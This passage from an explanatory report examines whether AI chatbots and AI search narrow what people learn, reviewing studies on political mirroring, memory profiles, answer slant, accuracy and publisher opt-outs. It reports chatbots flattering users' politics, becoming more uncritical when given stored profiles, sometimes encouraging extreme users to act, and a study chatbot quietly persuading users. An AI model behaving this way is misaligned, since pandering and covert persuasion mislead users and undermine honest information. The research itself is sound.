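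The chatbots also tailored their recommendations when nobody had mentioned politics. ChatGPT recommended health-food and vegan restaurants to the progressive activist about three times as often as to any other character. Grok made 98% of its recommendations of Naomi Klein's books to the progressive. ChatGPT recommended George Orwell, who was a socialist, mostly to the right-wing populist. Tailoring restaurant recommendations is harmless, but a reading list that depends on someone's politics is close to what Pariser feared.

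Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound, because their characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. The ChatGPT model they tested was GPT-4o, which had the flattery problem, so their results may show ChatGPT near its most agreeable.

They also looked at 7,674 real political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older versions of ChatGPT. They scored the user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary in each conversation on a scale from −1 to +1, counting phrases such as "illegal immigrant" as conservative and "undocumented worker" as liberal. When a user's score was 1 point more conservative, ChatGPT's was about 0.32 points more conservative. Repeating a user's terms is very different from agreeing with the user, but the pattern appeared among real users, most of whom had given ChatGPT very little information.

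#### Differences by subject and by system

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested newer models from six developers in 7,500 scripted conversations. In the abortion script, the user revealed a view over several messages, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if it set out both sides without choosing one.

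| System | Abortion answers that took a position | Range of average positions, from one group of users to another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Too few answers to compare |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | None |

Only GPT-5.5 answered most people, and its positions shifted toward their politics. DeepSeek's shifted much further, but it rarely answered. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else. A conservative who gets an answer from Claude can't tell that a liberal would probably have got a refusal, so a filter bubble can result partly from which users a chatbot refuses to answer.

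All six systems agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, so all of them can mirror a user, and the restraint on abortion looks like a choice by developers. On climate change, four of the six gave strong sceptics and strong believers practically the same answer. Gemma took no position in almost half of its replies to sceptics. Grok's average score fell from 9.64 for a user it knew nothing about to 6.78 for a strong sceptic, on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, Grok called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Every system condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it.

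Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (2026) reports on a study of 21 models, all of which shifted towards the user's bias. Timoneda's results suggest that most models do this on some subjects and very few do on others. An overall score for political mirroring would combine results on pizza, abortion and Nazism, and so would not accurately describe how models respond on any of them.

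### Real people and stored profiles

Simulated users reveal their politics at times the researchers choose. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and Penn State instead asked 38 American students to use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics such as statistics, recipes and job applications. The researchers then tested how other models would respond to the same students with and without that chat history.

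To test personal advice, Jain and colleagues adapted ten stories from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. The forum had judged every storyteller to be in the wrong, and Jain and colleagues counted how often each of five models found no fault with the storyteller. They gave the model the student's whole conversation in some trials and a short profile distilled from it in others. The profile is roughly what a chatbot's memory stores.

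The profiles had the largest effect on three of the five models. They raised the share of uncritical replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full conversations contained more information but raised the share by only 12, 2 and 4 points. For Llama 4 Scout, the conversations raised it by 25 points, while the profiles had no significant effect. Neither had a significant effect on GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the test.

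The profile had more effect than the conversation it summarised, probably because it came with an instruction to personalise the answer. If so, much of the extra agreement came from that instruction, which a developer could quickly reword. Some of the rest had nothing to do with the user, because when Jain and colleagues filled the history with unrelated conversations written by a machine, Llama still became more agreeable by 15 points and Gemini by 9.

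The political test used only two models. Each one explained a possible US government policy on a subject such as taxes or immigration, once with the student's history and once without. The students rated on a four-point scale how close each explanation was to their own views. History alone made no significant difference. But when the model could correctly infer a student's politics, its explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%.

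In Zewe's MIT News article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warns that people who outsource their thinking to a chatbot may end up in an echo chamber they can't escape. The experiment supports only part of that warning. It shows that some models echo users they have information about, but it didn't measure whether the students' opinions changed or whether they could escape an echo chamber. The political result is also fragile because the experiment had only 38 participants.

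An earlier paper, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), tested ChatGPT's memory and its custom instructions, which are standing notes that users write for the chatbot. It entered statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters and then asked eight questions about other subjects. The answers shifted with the politics that ChatGPT had inferred. Without any information about the user, ChatGPT's answers were most like those it gave to left-leaning users. If that is still true, memory changes the answers more for conservatives than for liberals.

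None of these studies gave some people a chatbot with memory and others a chatbot without it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*, with 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. People's opinions of the chatbot's competence and usefulness changed over the week, as did how close they felt to it, but more because they talked to it every day than because it was personalised. Personalisation did affect what people disclosed and how they felt about seeking advice. The subject wasn't politics, but the result suggests that researchers who study memory by interviewing people before and after they use a chatbot, without a comparison group, could easily mistake the effects of familiarity for effects of memory.

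### Agreeing with partisans and moderating them

John Burn-Murdoch's simulations for the Financial Times seem to contradict all this. According to Hvylya, Burn-Murdoch had chatbots discuss 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, with simulated users. Half of the users had no political background, and the other half had opinions modelled on those of real Americans. He matched users to chatbots using polling on which partisans prefer which chatbot. Most users moved slightly to the left, but those on the far left moved back towards the centre. On average, the chatbots moved hardliners on both sides away from extreme beliefs, even when the chatbots had information about the user's politics.

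Timoneda's figures for GPT-5.5 show that a chatbot can pander to users while still giving them answers more moderate than their own views. On the ten-point abortion scale, its answers average 4.82 for strong conservatives, 8.40 for strong liberals, and 6.79 for users who have revealed nothing. A strong conservative whose own view is 1 would therefore get an answer about 2 points closer to that view than an unknown user would, but still nearly 4 points away from it. If that conservative and a strong liberal whose view is 10 each adopted the answer they got, they would be 3.6 points apart instead of 9. They would still disagree more than if GPT-5.5 had given them both the same answer.

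Whether this counts as a bubble depends on the comparison. Bisbee and Timoneda compare what different users get, as Pariser's idea requires, and by that measure GPT-5.5 creates a mild bubble on abortion. Burn-Murdoch compares users' views before and after the conversation, which matters more for polarisation. A third option is to compare the chatbot's answers with what the person would have read instead. Robertson's volunteers chose sources that were more partisan than Google's results, so for some people even a pandering chatbot may be more moderate than the sources they would choose themselves.

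This reconciliation doesn't cover every system. When DeepSeek answered strong conservatives about abortion, its answers averaged 0.09, which would not moderate anyone's views. Burn-Murdoch's result is also an average, so most hardliners could drift towards the centre while a few move further out. *AI Pandering* found the strongest pandering with the most extreme characters, whom ChatGPT and Grok sometimes encouraged to take action in the real world. A simulated user's response after a conversation is also only a language model's prediction of how a person would respond, and real people may be more stubborn.

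### What people ask and what they learn

Chatbots could also widen the part of the gap that comes from the question. In an early experiment, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao found that people asked more one-sided questions with a conversational search system built on a language model than with ordinary web search. A chatbot that expressed the user's own opinion made the bias worse. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used models that are several generations old and ran before memory was a normal feature of chatbots.

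A recent experiment on choosing live events, a far less contentious subject, suggests why people might ask narrower questions. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) had people in New York and New Jersey choose from several thousand concerts, plays and sports events, with a chance of winning tickets to the one they picked. Some used menus and a search box, some only a chatbot, and some menus with an AI-powered search box. People who had only the chatbot spent 26% more time searching and ended up with events they valued less. Without a menu showing what was available, they asked for the kinds of events they already had in mind and often searched too narrowly.

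Allu and Kagan call this an echo chamber, although the software had no information about anyone's tastes. The effect was small for people who were looking for a particular band or team, and newer models did no better than an old one. The same mechanism could well apply to learning about immigration, though that is different from choosing a night out. Someone who has never heard of an argument can't ask about it, just as Bender didn't know to ask about medical plans.

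If chatbots narrow what people find, chatbot users should learn fewer arguments from the other side. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, tested a similar idea with 194 people and four old debates, such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. Participants listed arguments for and against, researched the subject with either a search engine or a chatbot, and then listed arguments again. The researchers counted the new arguments and graded how well people explained their own position. They predicted that the chatbot group would do worse on both measures but found no significant difference on either.

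This is mildly reassuring about chatbots in general, but it is weak evidence about filter bubbles. Each participant had a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot that had no memory of them, so it had hardly anything to adapt to. Most people have also already heard the arguments about school uniforms. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen cite experiments by Melumad and Yun, with more than 10,000 participants, in which people who learned from AI summaries gained shallower knowledge than people who searched the web. A study of 194 people could easily miss such a difference, especially if it is small.

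### Political conversations are rare

A political filter bubble also requires people to talk to chatbots about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, just before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of those conversations were about elections or voting, and fewer than 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

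Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, it quietly argued against some users' opinion of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The researchers chose this issue partly because it relates to work, money and AI, which people often discuss, but after five weeks only a third of those users had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and some suggested topics to the home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end.

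The effect on opinion was 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued with people had an effect of 0.36, about ten times as large. A short remark in a conversation about something else doesn't seem to persuade many people, and those who were likely to hear more of the remarks didn't change their opinions any more than the others did. Slightly friendlier wording in an occasional answer would probably not have a much larger effect.

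But the experiment tested a chatbot that argued against its users, and mirroring their views may work differently. Users noticed the stealth persuasion to some extent. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the comparison group did and were less inclined to keep using it, so a company that tried this would risk losing users. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement has the opposite effect. Users are also much less likely to complain about a bubble than about an argument, so a bubble could last for years. And because a bubble keeps opinions as they are, an experiment that measures whether people change their minds would show no effect.

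### What a decisive study would measure

The best available design would combine parts of these studies. It would follow real people for at least several months, randomly giving some a chatbot with memory and others the same chatbot without it. A third group could use a search engine, to show what people would otherwise have found. Both versions of the chatbot would need the same instructions about tone. Otherwise, as with Jain's profiles, the study couldn't separate the effect of knowing a user from the effect of being told to please them.

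The researchers would save every political question and ask it again with a blank profile and with the profile of someone on the other side. As in the example of Ana and Ben, this would separate the effect of the profile from the effect of the question. They should also repeat the questions with unrelated material of the same length in place of the profile, because some models become more agreeable after any long conversation.

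Besides scoring the answers for slant, the researchers should record separately which facts an answer includes, which sources it cites, how confident it sounds and whether it takes a position. Bisbee's results on vaccines and elections show that the wording can change while the facts stay the same. Softer wording would be a minor problem, and might even be polite, if everyone still got the same facts. The problem Pariser described would arise if one side were never told that investigators found no evidence of mass illegal voting.

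Participants would also need to answer questions, and the most informative would ask them to state the other side's best arguments and estimate facts that partisans dispute, because a bubble should affect what people know before it affects how they vote. Researchers would need records of participants' other reading to tell whether the chatbot replaced partisan websites or a broader mix of news, and therefore whether a mildly slanted answer had made their information better or worse.

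Sample size is a serious obstacle. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their main comparison and a standard error of 0.018, so a study of that size can reliably detect effects of about 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people, or roughly 10,000. Researchers could reduce that number by recruiting people who already discuss politics with chatbots, but the results would apply only to a small and unusually political group.

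A study like this wouldn't necessarily need a company's permission. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to have their usual chatbot write a handoff document, then loaded it into the new chatbot so that those participants wouldn't have to start over. Researchers could use the same method to begin with profiles that people had built up over years, then remove the profiles for half of the participants.

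## What changes when people get one answer instead of a list

People who hold the single-answer view would worry even about a chatbot that gave everybody the same answer, because readers would have less to choose from than in a list of links. But a list also influences its readers, and researchers were measuring that influence years before ChatGPT.

### How much the order of a list matters

People mostly click on results near the top of the page, so a search engine's ranking largely determines what they read. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, one of many papers by the psychologist Robert Epstein, suggests that people learn this habit from easy questions. The top result for the capital of Kentucky is always right. After many such searches, people also trust the top result for the best brand of guitar, although that question has no single right answer.

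In 2015 Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on whether this trust could influence votes. Their 4,556 participants, in the United States and India, used a mock search engine that ranked pages to favour one candidate. Epstein and Robertson reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by up to 80% in some demographic groups. According to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication on other topics, the 8.6% of people who noticed the bias in an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans shifted even further than the rest.

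These percentages are easy to misread because they measure growth in the favoured candidate's support. Suppose 100 undecided voters are split evenly between two candidates, and after a biased search 60 prefer the candidate the results favoured. His support has grown by 20%, but only 10 voters have changed their minds. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig notes in *Watching the watchers* that the paper's summary gives the figure of 20% or more, while Epstein cites "as many as 80% of voters in some demographic groups" in his articles and interviews.

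Reason magazine reports Epstein's claim that by 2015 Google's search engine was deciding more than a quarter of the world's national elections. He based this estimate on a comparison of real winning margins with the shifts in his experiments. But real voters also hear from friends, television and the other candidate. The experiments show how a biased ranking could affect people who have little other information, and they provide no evidence that Google's ranking is biased.

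Still, the experiments show a less sharp contrast between a list and an answer than Shah and Bender's examples suggest. To find out whether a written answer itself influences people, researchers have to separate what it says from where it appears. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* by showing 2,004 people mock results pages about disputed health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms.

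A summary moved people's attitudes towards its stance by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Its position on the page mattered less. Summaries of harms moved attitudes 0.17 standard deviations more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle. For summaries of benefits, the difference was 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. People's intentions and the policies they supported changed clearly only when the summary was about harms. The written answer therefore seems to have an effect beyond appearing first, but Xu and colleagues deliberately made their summaries one-sided, and a typical AI Overview may be more balanced.

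### Fewer sources, and different ones

In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini with web search typically cited three sources, compared with nine or ten for Google. The systems also drew on different websites. Huang and colleagues compared the 100 sites each system cited most, measuring overlap as the share of all sites on either list that appeared on both. The overlap between GPT-4o-mini and Google's ordinary results was 25%, or about 40 shared sites. Between Google's ordinary results and its own AI Overviews, it was 68%, or about 81 shared sites.

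| Share of citations | Google's ordinary results | Google's AI Overviews | GPT-4o-mini with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and forums | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Encyclopaedias and reference sites | About 10% | About 10% | 27.3% |
| News | 1.7% | 2.4% | 7.2% |

Huang and colleagues call the result an "answer bubble". Unlike a filter bubble, it depends on which company's system someone uses, not on who they are.

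A cited source may have had little influence on the answer. Huang and colleagues used software to split 1,100 answers from each system into single facts and estimate how well each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, pages from forums and social media scored 22 percentage points below the average for the pages cited alongside them. Someone who sees Reddit among the sources may assume that the answer draws on ordinary people's experience when it hardly does. Long pages also seemed to have more influence than short ones, but much of that difference disappeared when the researchers averaged the scores differently.

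#### Confident wording

Answers written with search were more assertive only because cautious words declined more than words of certainty. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's answers without search and 1.5% with it, a fall of 40%. In AI Overviews they made up 1.0%. The paper's headline figure, a fall of "up to 60%", compares OpenAI's model without search to Google's product, which runs on a different model, so adding search can't be the whole explanation. Words of certainty such as "always" were also rarer, by 30% and 50% in the same two comparisons.

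GPT-4o-mini's answers were also longer with search. An 87-word answer with 2.5% cautious words contains about 2.2 of them, and a 140-word answer with 1.5% contains 2.1. So the model seems to have hedged about as often per answer as it did without search, but added more plain statements. The search results may have justified the more confident tone, but Huang and colleagues didn't check whether they did or whether readers noticed the tone.

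Their figures may not describe ChatGPT as people use it now. They tested GPT-4o-mini through an API, which programmers use, rather than the ChatGPT app. They ran the Google searches from one town in Illinois, and the questions date from around 2018 and are mostly factual. A newer chatbot that runs several searches before replying could easily cite more than three pages. The same test on Perplexity's search, with a model from Grok's developer, supported the main findings.

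#### Counting the sources that matter

Counting links overstates the variety in a list, because hardly anyone gives the ninth result as much attention as the first. Economists and ecologists have a measure for such cases, the effective number, which here is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one source's share of the reader's attention, or of the answer's content. N is 5 when five sources have equal shares, and only slightly above 1 when one of the five has nearly all the attention.

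Suppose seven results on a page get 40%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 5% of the attention. The squares add up to 0.24, so N is about 4.2. Now suppose an answer takes 70% of its content from one source, 20% from another and 10% from a third. The squares add up to 0.54, and N is about 1.9. By this measure the seven-link list has a little over twice as much variety as the three-source answer. (These shares are invented for illustration.)

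The effective number of 4.2 could describe one person who reads all seven pages, or a hundred people who open one page each, 40 of whom choose the top result. In the second case, each reader has an effective number of 1, and only the group as a whole has 4.2. If the same hundred people all read the synthesised answer instead, the effective number is 1.9 for each reader and for the group. A single answer can therefore give most people more variety than they had before while reducing the variety across the public as a whole.

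The tenant in Shah and Bender's example needs variety for herself. She would lose a lot from getting a single answer if she usually reads down the page, but she may gain if she would have rung whichever organisation came first. Matthews, by contrast, hopes that people as a group will share a picture of reality, and a fall from 4.2 to 1.9 is roughly the change he wants.

A large field experiment suggests that the group's number needn't fall. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses 37,561 readers who used the search box on The Washington Post's website in October and early November 2024. The newspaper randomly gave some of them ordinary results and others similar results below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. AI search spread readers' collective attention more widely and increased the information they had in common. Both could happen if an answer cites articles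 that few people would have found in a list and gives much the same account to everyone who asks. But every article came from one newspaper, whose editors had already chosen what to publish, and an answer drawn from the open web has far more material to leave out.

### Whether people look past the answer

Citations can give people room to doubt an answer if they open them, but they rarely do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, used a month of browsing data from 900 American adults who agreed to be tracked. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without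 one.

Google called the method flawed and the set of searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The company has an obvious interest in disputing the study, but reading the figures as the effect of the summaries is a problem because Google doesn't add summaries at random. In Pew's data, they appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of those with ten words or more. Someone who types "facebook" wants a link and will click on it, while someone who types a full question may be satisfied with an extract, even without an AI summary. This probably explains part of the gap between the 8% and 15% click rates. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same click rates from 2025 data, says it can't make causal claims.

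This objection applies less to the 1% figure because it involves no comparison. The figure may be slightly low, since Pew Research Center recorded only the first three links in each summary, but the true rate would have to be many times higher to show that readers usually check the sources.

Without a summary, 15% of visits to a results page led to a click on a result. In the rest, people searched again, went elsewhere or stopped. Few people carefully compared several links even before AI summaries, at least for everyday searches, so a test of the single-answer view should compare the summary with how people actually use a list.

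In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults said they at least occasionally read the AI summaries at the top of search results. The share was 72% among people under 30 and 38% among those 65 and over. Another 10% of adults weren't sure, which suggests that some people can't tell a summary from the rest of the page.

There is less evidence on clicks in 2026. PPC Land reports that in first-quarter data from the research firm Datos, people in the United States revised and resubmitted about 15–16% of their searches, much as before. The search analyst Rand Fishkin saw "a rare spot of hope for publishers" in the figures. But the data cover only desktop computers, and about two-thirds of searches happen on phones.

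### The slant of the default answer

If many people get the same answer and few look past it, any political slant in that answer reaches them all.

For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), The Washington Post put more than two dozen political questions to several companies' models, with personalisation off. A reporter read the answers and marked whether each contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. For instance, it endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy and abolishing the electoral college. Google's Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean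 left on political questions*.

Models built to appeal to conservatives also leaned left. Grok gave right-leaning answers more often than any other model did, but it gave purely left-leaning ones even more often. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one.

An important weakness of the test is that the Post limited every answer to 30 words. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context, and OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings. The format does seem to matter, since Claude took a position on abortion only 8% of the time in Timoneda's longer scripted conversations. But Gemini fit both sides into 30 words, so the limit doesn't force a model to choose one. The Post also asked each question five times, and the balance of arguments hardly changed.

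Gemini's habit of giving two sides has a drawback too, because it can make a fringe position look respectable. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for the United States using its army to conquer territory for resources. A rule that every question gets two sides spares the company from deciding which questions deserve them, but it doesn't show how well supported each side is, which was Shah and Bender's objection to a simple note that sources disagree.

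The Post also didn't test what a list of search results would have shown for the same questions. The first page of Google results might lean left, right or neither, so the Post's test doesn't show whether people who move from search to ChatGPT get more slanted information than before.

#### Whether a slant changes opinions

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, did use Wikipedia as the comparison, which many people would accept as fair. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events: the Seattle general strike of 1919, and the student protests of 1968 that led to departments of ethnic studies. Some read Wikipedia's version. Others read one that GPT-4o wrote, either with no political instructions or when told to take a liberal or conservative view. Every version was factually accurate, and only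 the framing differed. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

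GPT-4o's ordinary framing moved opinions about half as far as its deliberately liberal framing. Shu and colleagues describe this as a change from a moderate stance to leaning towards a somewhat liberal one, which overstates a shift of a tenth of a point. The effect was too small to detect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and participants answered right after reading, so it may have faded by the next day. Still, it was about four times the effect of Velez's chatbot, perhaps because people who ask about a strike read the whole answer, whereas Velez's users met the argument only in passing.

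Both events involve protest movements, and a model might lean differently on other subjects. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined software that summarises the news article a reader has open. Overall, the summaries were less politically biased than the articles, but they drifted left on subjects that Americans associate with Democrats. Of the neutral articles on gender and diversity, 14% got a left-leaning summary and 3% a right-leaning one. The outlet also mattered, as neutral articles from right-leaning outlets got a right-leaning summary 9% of the time and a left-leaning one 1% of the time.

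Having a source text probably restrains a summariser. A chatbot that answers an open question about the electoral college has to select which arguments to include, and in the Post's test its selections mostly favoured one side. Companies have a reason to correct this. In the research on which the Post modelled its test, 10,000 Americans judged AI answers, and Andrew Hall, who worked on it, says they preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's position.

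### How accurate the answers are

If answers were often wrong, plain error would matter more than slant, and journalists have found many errors in answers about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) and the BBC organised the largest study, in which 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries assessed AI assistants' answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major inaccuracy, such as an invented detail or outdated information, in 20%. Problems with sources, including missing, misleading and wrong attributions, appeared in 31%, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*.

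The 45% figure depends heavily on Gemini, which had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of the other assistants, largely because it handled sources poorly. The broadcasters also had a stake in the results, since they were judging products that use their reporting and may take away their audience. Their stake doesn't change whether a detail was invented, but it may have affected which attribution faults they counted as significant. The EBU report notes improvements since an earlier BBC study, and the models have changed a great deal since then.

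In a newer test, the company Forum AI still found frequent errors. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI also reports that 90% of the election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", but that number is less informative because an answer with no errors fails if the assessors dislike its choice of sources.

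These results can be reconciled with the finding that AI browsers summarise news accurately, because the tasks are different. A browser summarises a page the reader has already chosen. An assistant asked about an election has to find the right pages, notice which are out of date and combine the information, and it can make mistakes at each step. The EBU's figures fit this explanation, since sourcing errors were more common than factual errors.

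None of the accuracy studies measured what a reader would have learned from a list of links. Search results also contain outdated articles and false claims, and a person who reads only the headlines can misunderstand the story. An error rate of 20% or 36% is bad by a newspaper's standards, but it is unknown whether ordinary search does better.

Whatever the error rate, a list has the advantage that readers can see when its sources contradict each other. Huang and colleagues cite an audit of questions about baby care and pregnancy in which Google's AI Overviews and its older Featured Snippets, short extracts taken from a web page, disagreed 33% of the time. A parent who sees both on one page has a reason to look further, while a parent who sees only one gets no such warning and is unlikely to open the cited pages to check.

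### Follow-up questions, rival chatbots and better sources

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask for the opposing case, or for more organisations that help tenants, and get a reply in seconds. The Reuters Institute found that asking follow-up questions is already the most common way of using chatbots for news. Follow-up questions give the reader an obvious way to continue, but they do less to widen the range of what people see, because people have to suspect that something is missing before they ask for it, and the reply comes from the system that left it out. There seems to be no good evidence yet on how often people use follow-up questions to look for rival sources, or on what they learn when they do.

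Competition might also restore some variety. Suppose half the public uses one chatbot and half uses another. Each chatbot takes 70%, 20% and 10% of its content from three sources, and the two share no sources. The public's effective number doubles from 1.9 to 3.7, nearly that of the list, but each person's number stays at 1.9 unless they use both chatbots. If the two draw on the same three sources, the public's number doesn't rise. Huang's systems fall between these cases, since GPT-4o-mini and AI Overviews shared roughly 40 of their 100 most-cited sites. Different sources also don't guarantee different arguments, since most companies' models leaned the same way in the Post's test.

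Competition also requires people to choose a system instead of using whatever came with their phone. In September 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) revised its proposals to make Google offer a choice of search services on Android phones and in the Chrome browser. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, reports that the choice screen would have twelve places, which AI assistants could compete for, and that Chrome users on computers and iPhones couldn't skip it. The consultation closed on 9 October. The CMA was still analysing the responses on 5 November, according to Wraight (2026), in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*.

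The best reply may be that the sources, though fewer, are better on average. GPT-4o-mini replaced most of the forum posts and social media in Google's results with encyclopaedias and news agencies. In Pew's data, 6% of the links in AI summaries went to American government websites, compared with 2% of those in ordinary results. The effective number of sources doesn't measure their quality, and three good sources can easily be worth more than seven poor ones. Fewer but better sources are clearly preferable for someone who wants to know when a treaty was signed.

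Favouring authoritative sources is less clearly good for Shah and Bender's tenant. An encyclopaedia can explain eviction law, but a local forum may be the only place where someone mentions which charity answers its phone. Google's ordinary results included Reddit for 42% of Huang's queries, and many people value Reddit for this kind of first-hand knowledge. A system that favours authoritative sources will tend to leave out such knowledge along with the rumours.

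### What publishers can refuse

All these systems depend on other people's writing. If readers stop at the answer, publishers lose the visits that pay for the articles, and future answers will have less to draw on. Publishers have mostly taken this complaint to competition authorities.

The UK acted first, when the CMA ordered Google on 3 June 2026 to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search, such as AI Overviews and the conversational AI Mode. Publishers can also refuse to let Google use it for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. In the CMA's *Publisher CR final decision*, "publisher" covers anyone who puts content on the web. The CMA could make this kind of order because it had already designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, a finding of entrenched market power that doesn't require proof of wrongdoing.

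Google must also attribute content clearly and accurately, give users a way to reach it, and explain how it uses publishers' material. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also requires Google to give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI features. Those figures could settle some of the dispute over Pew's data, at least for the publishers who receive them. Google has nine months to comply, until early March 2027. Controls for single pages, rather than whole sites, will need most of that time, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*. Google must also publish a report every six months during the first year.

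Google announced an opt-out the same day and plans to offer it worldwide. Its effect on the EU's case is still unclear. European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct* describes the antitrust investigation that the European Commission began in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without proper payment or a real chance to refuse. DW reports that the Commission is also examining whether Google puts rival developers of AI models at a disadvantage. In July 2026 the Commission asked publishers in a questionnaire whether they would use the opt-out, which Google says won't affect their ranking in ordinary results. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that the replies could decide the outcome of the case.

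French publishers want more than a right to refuse. Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026, and by August a press association had asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for them, according to *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 29 October, five French publisher groups also announced a complaint to the European Commission. They say they depend on Google to reach readers and have no effective control over how it uses their work. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that their public statement gives no traffic figures. The Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. The case remains open, and the Commission has no legal deadline for deciding it.

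The right to refuse may be of little use to a single publisher. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can write the answer from its competitors' articles, and the newspaper loses even the few readers who would have clicked on its citation. Withdrawing gives it bargaining power only if many others withdraw too, or if it has reporting that nobody else has. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026), a study of how websites have responded to Google's opt-out, found that they have generally stayed. This doesn't show that publishers are content with the terms, because each may stay only for fear that the others will.

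A successful opt-out could make answers worse for readers. If the source that supplied 70% of an answer withdraws and the other two fill the gap in their old proportions of two to one, the effective number of sources barely changes, from 1.9 to 1.8. But the answer has lost the source it relied on most, and the reader has no way to know. Paying sources would avoid this by giving good ones a reason to stay. But a company that pays some publishers has a new reason to draw on those it has already paid, and a small charity with a page about evictions is unlikely to be among them.

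## How the EU's Digital Services Act applies to a chatbot

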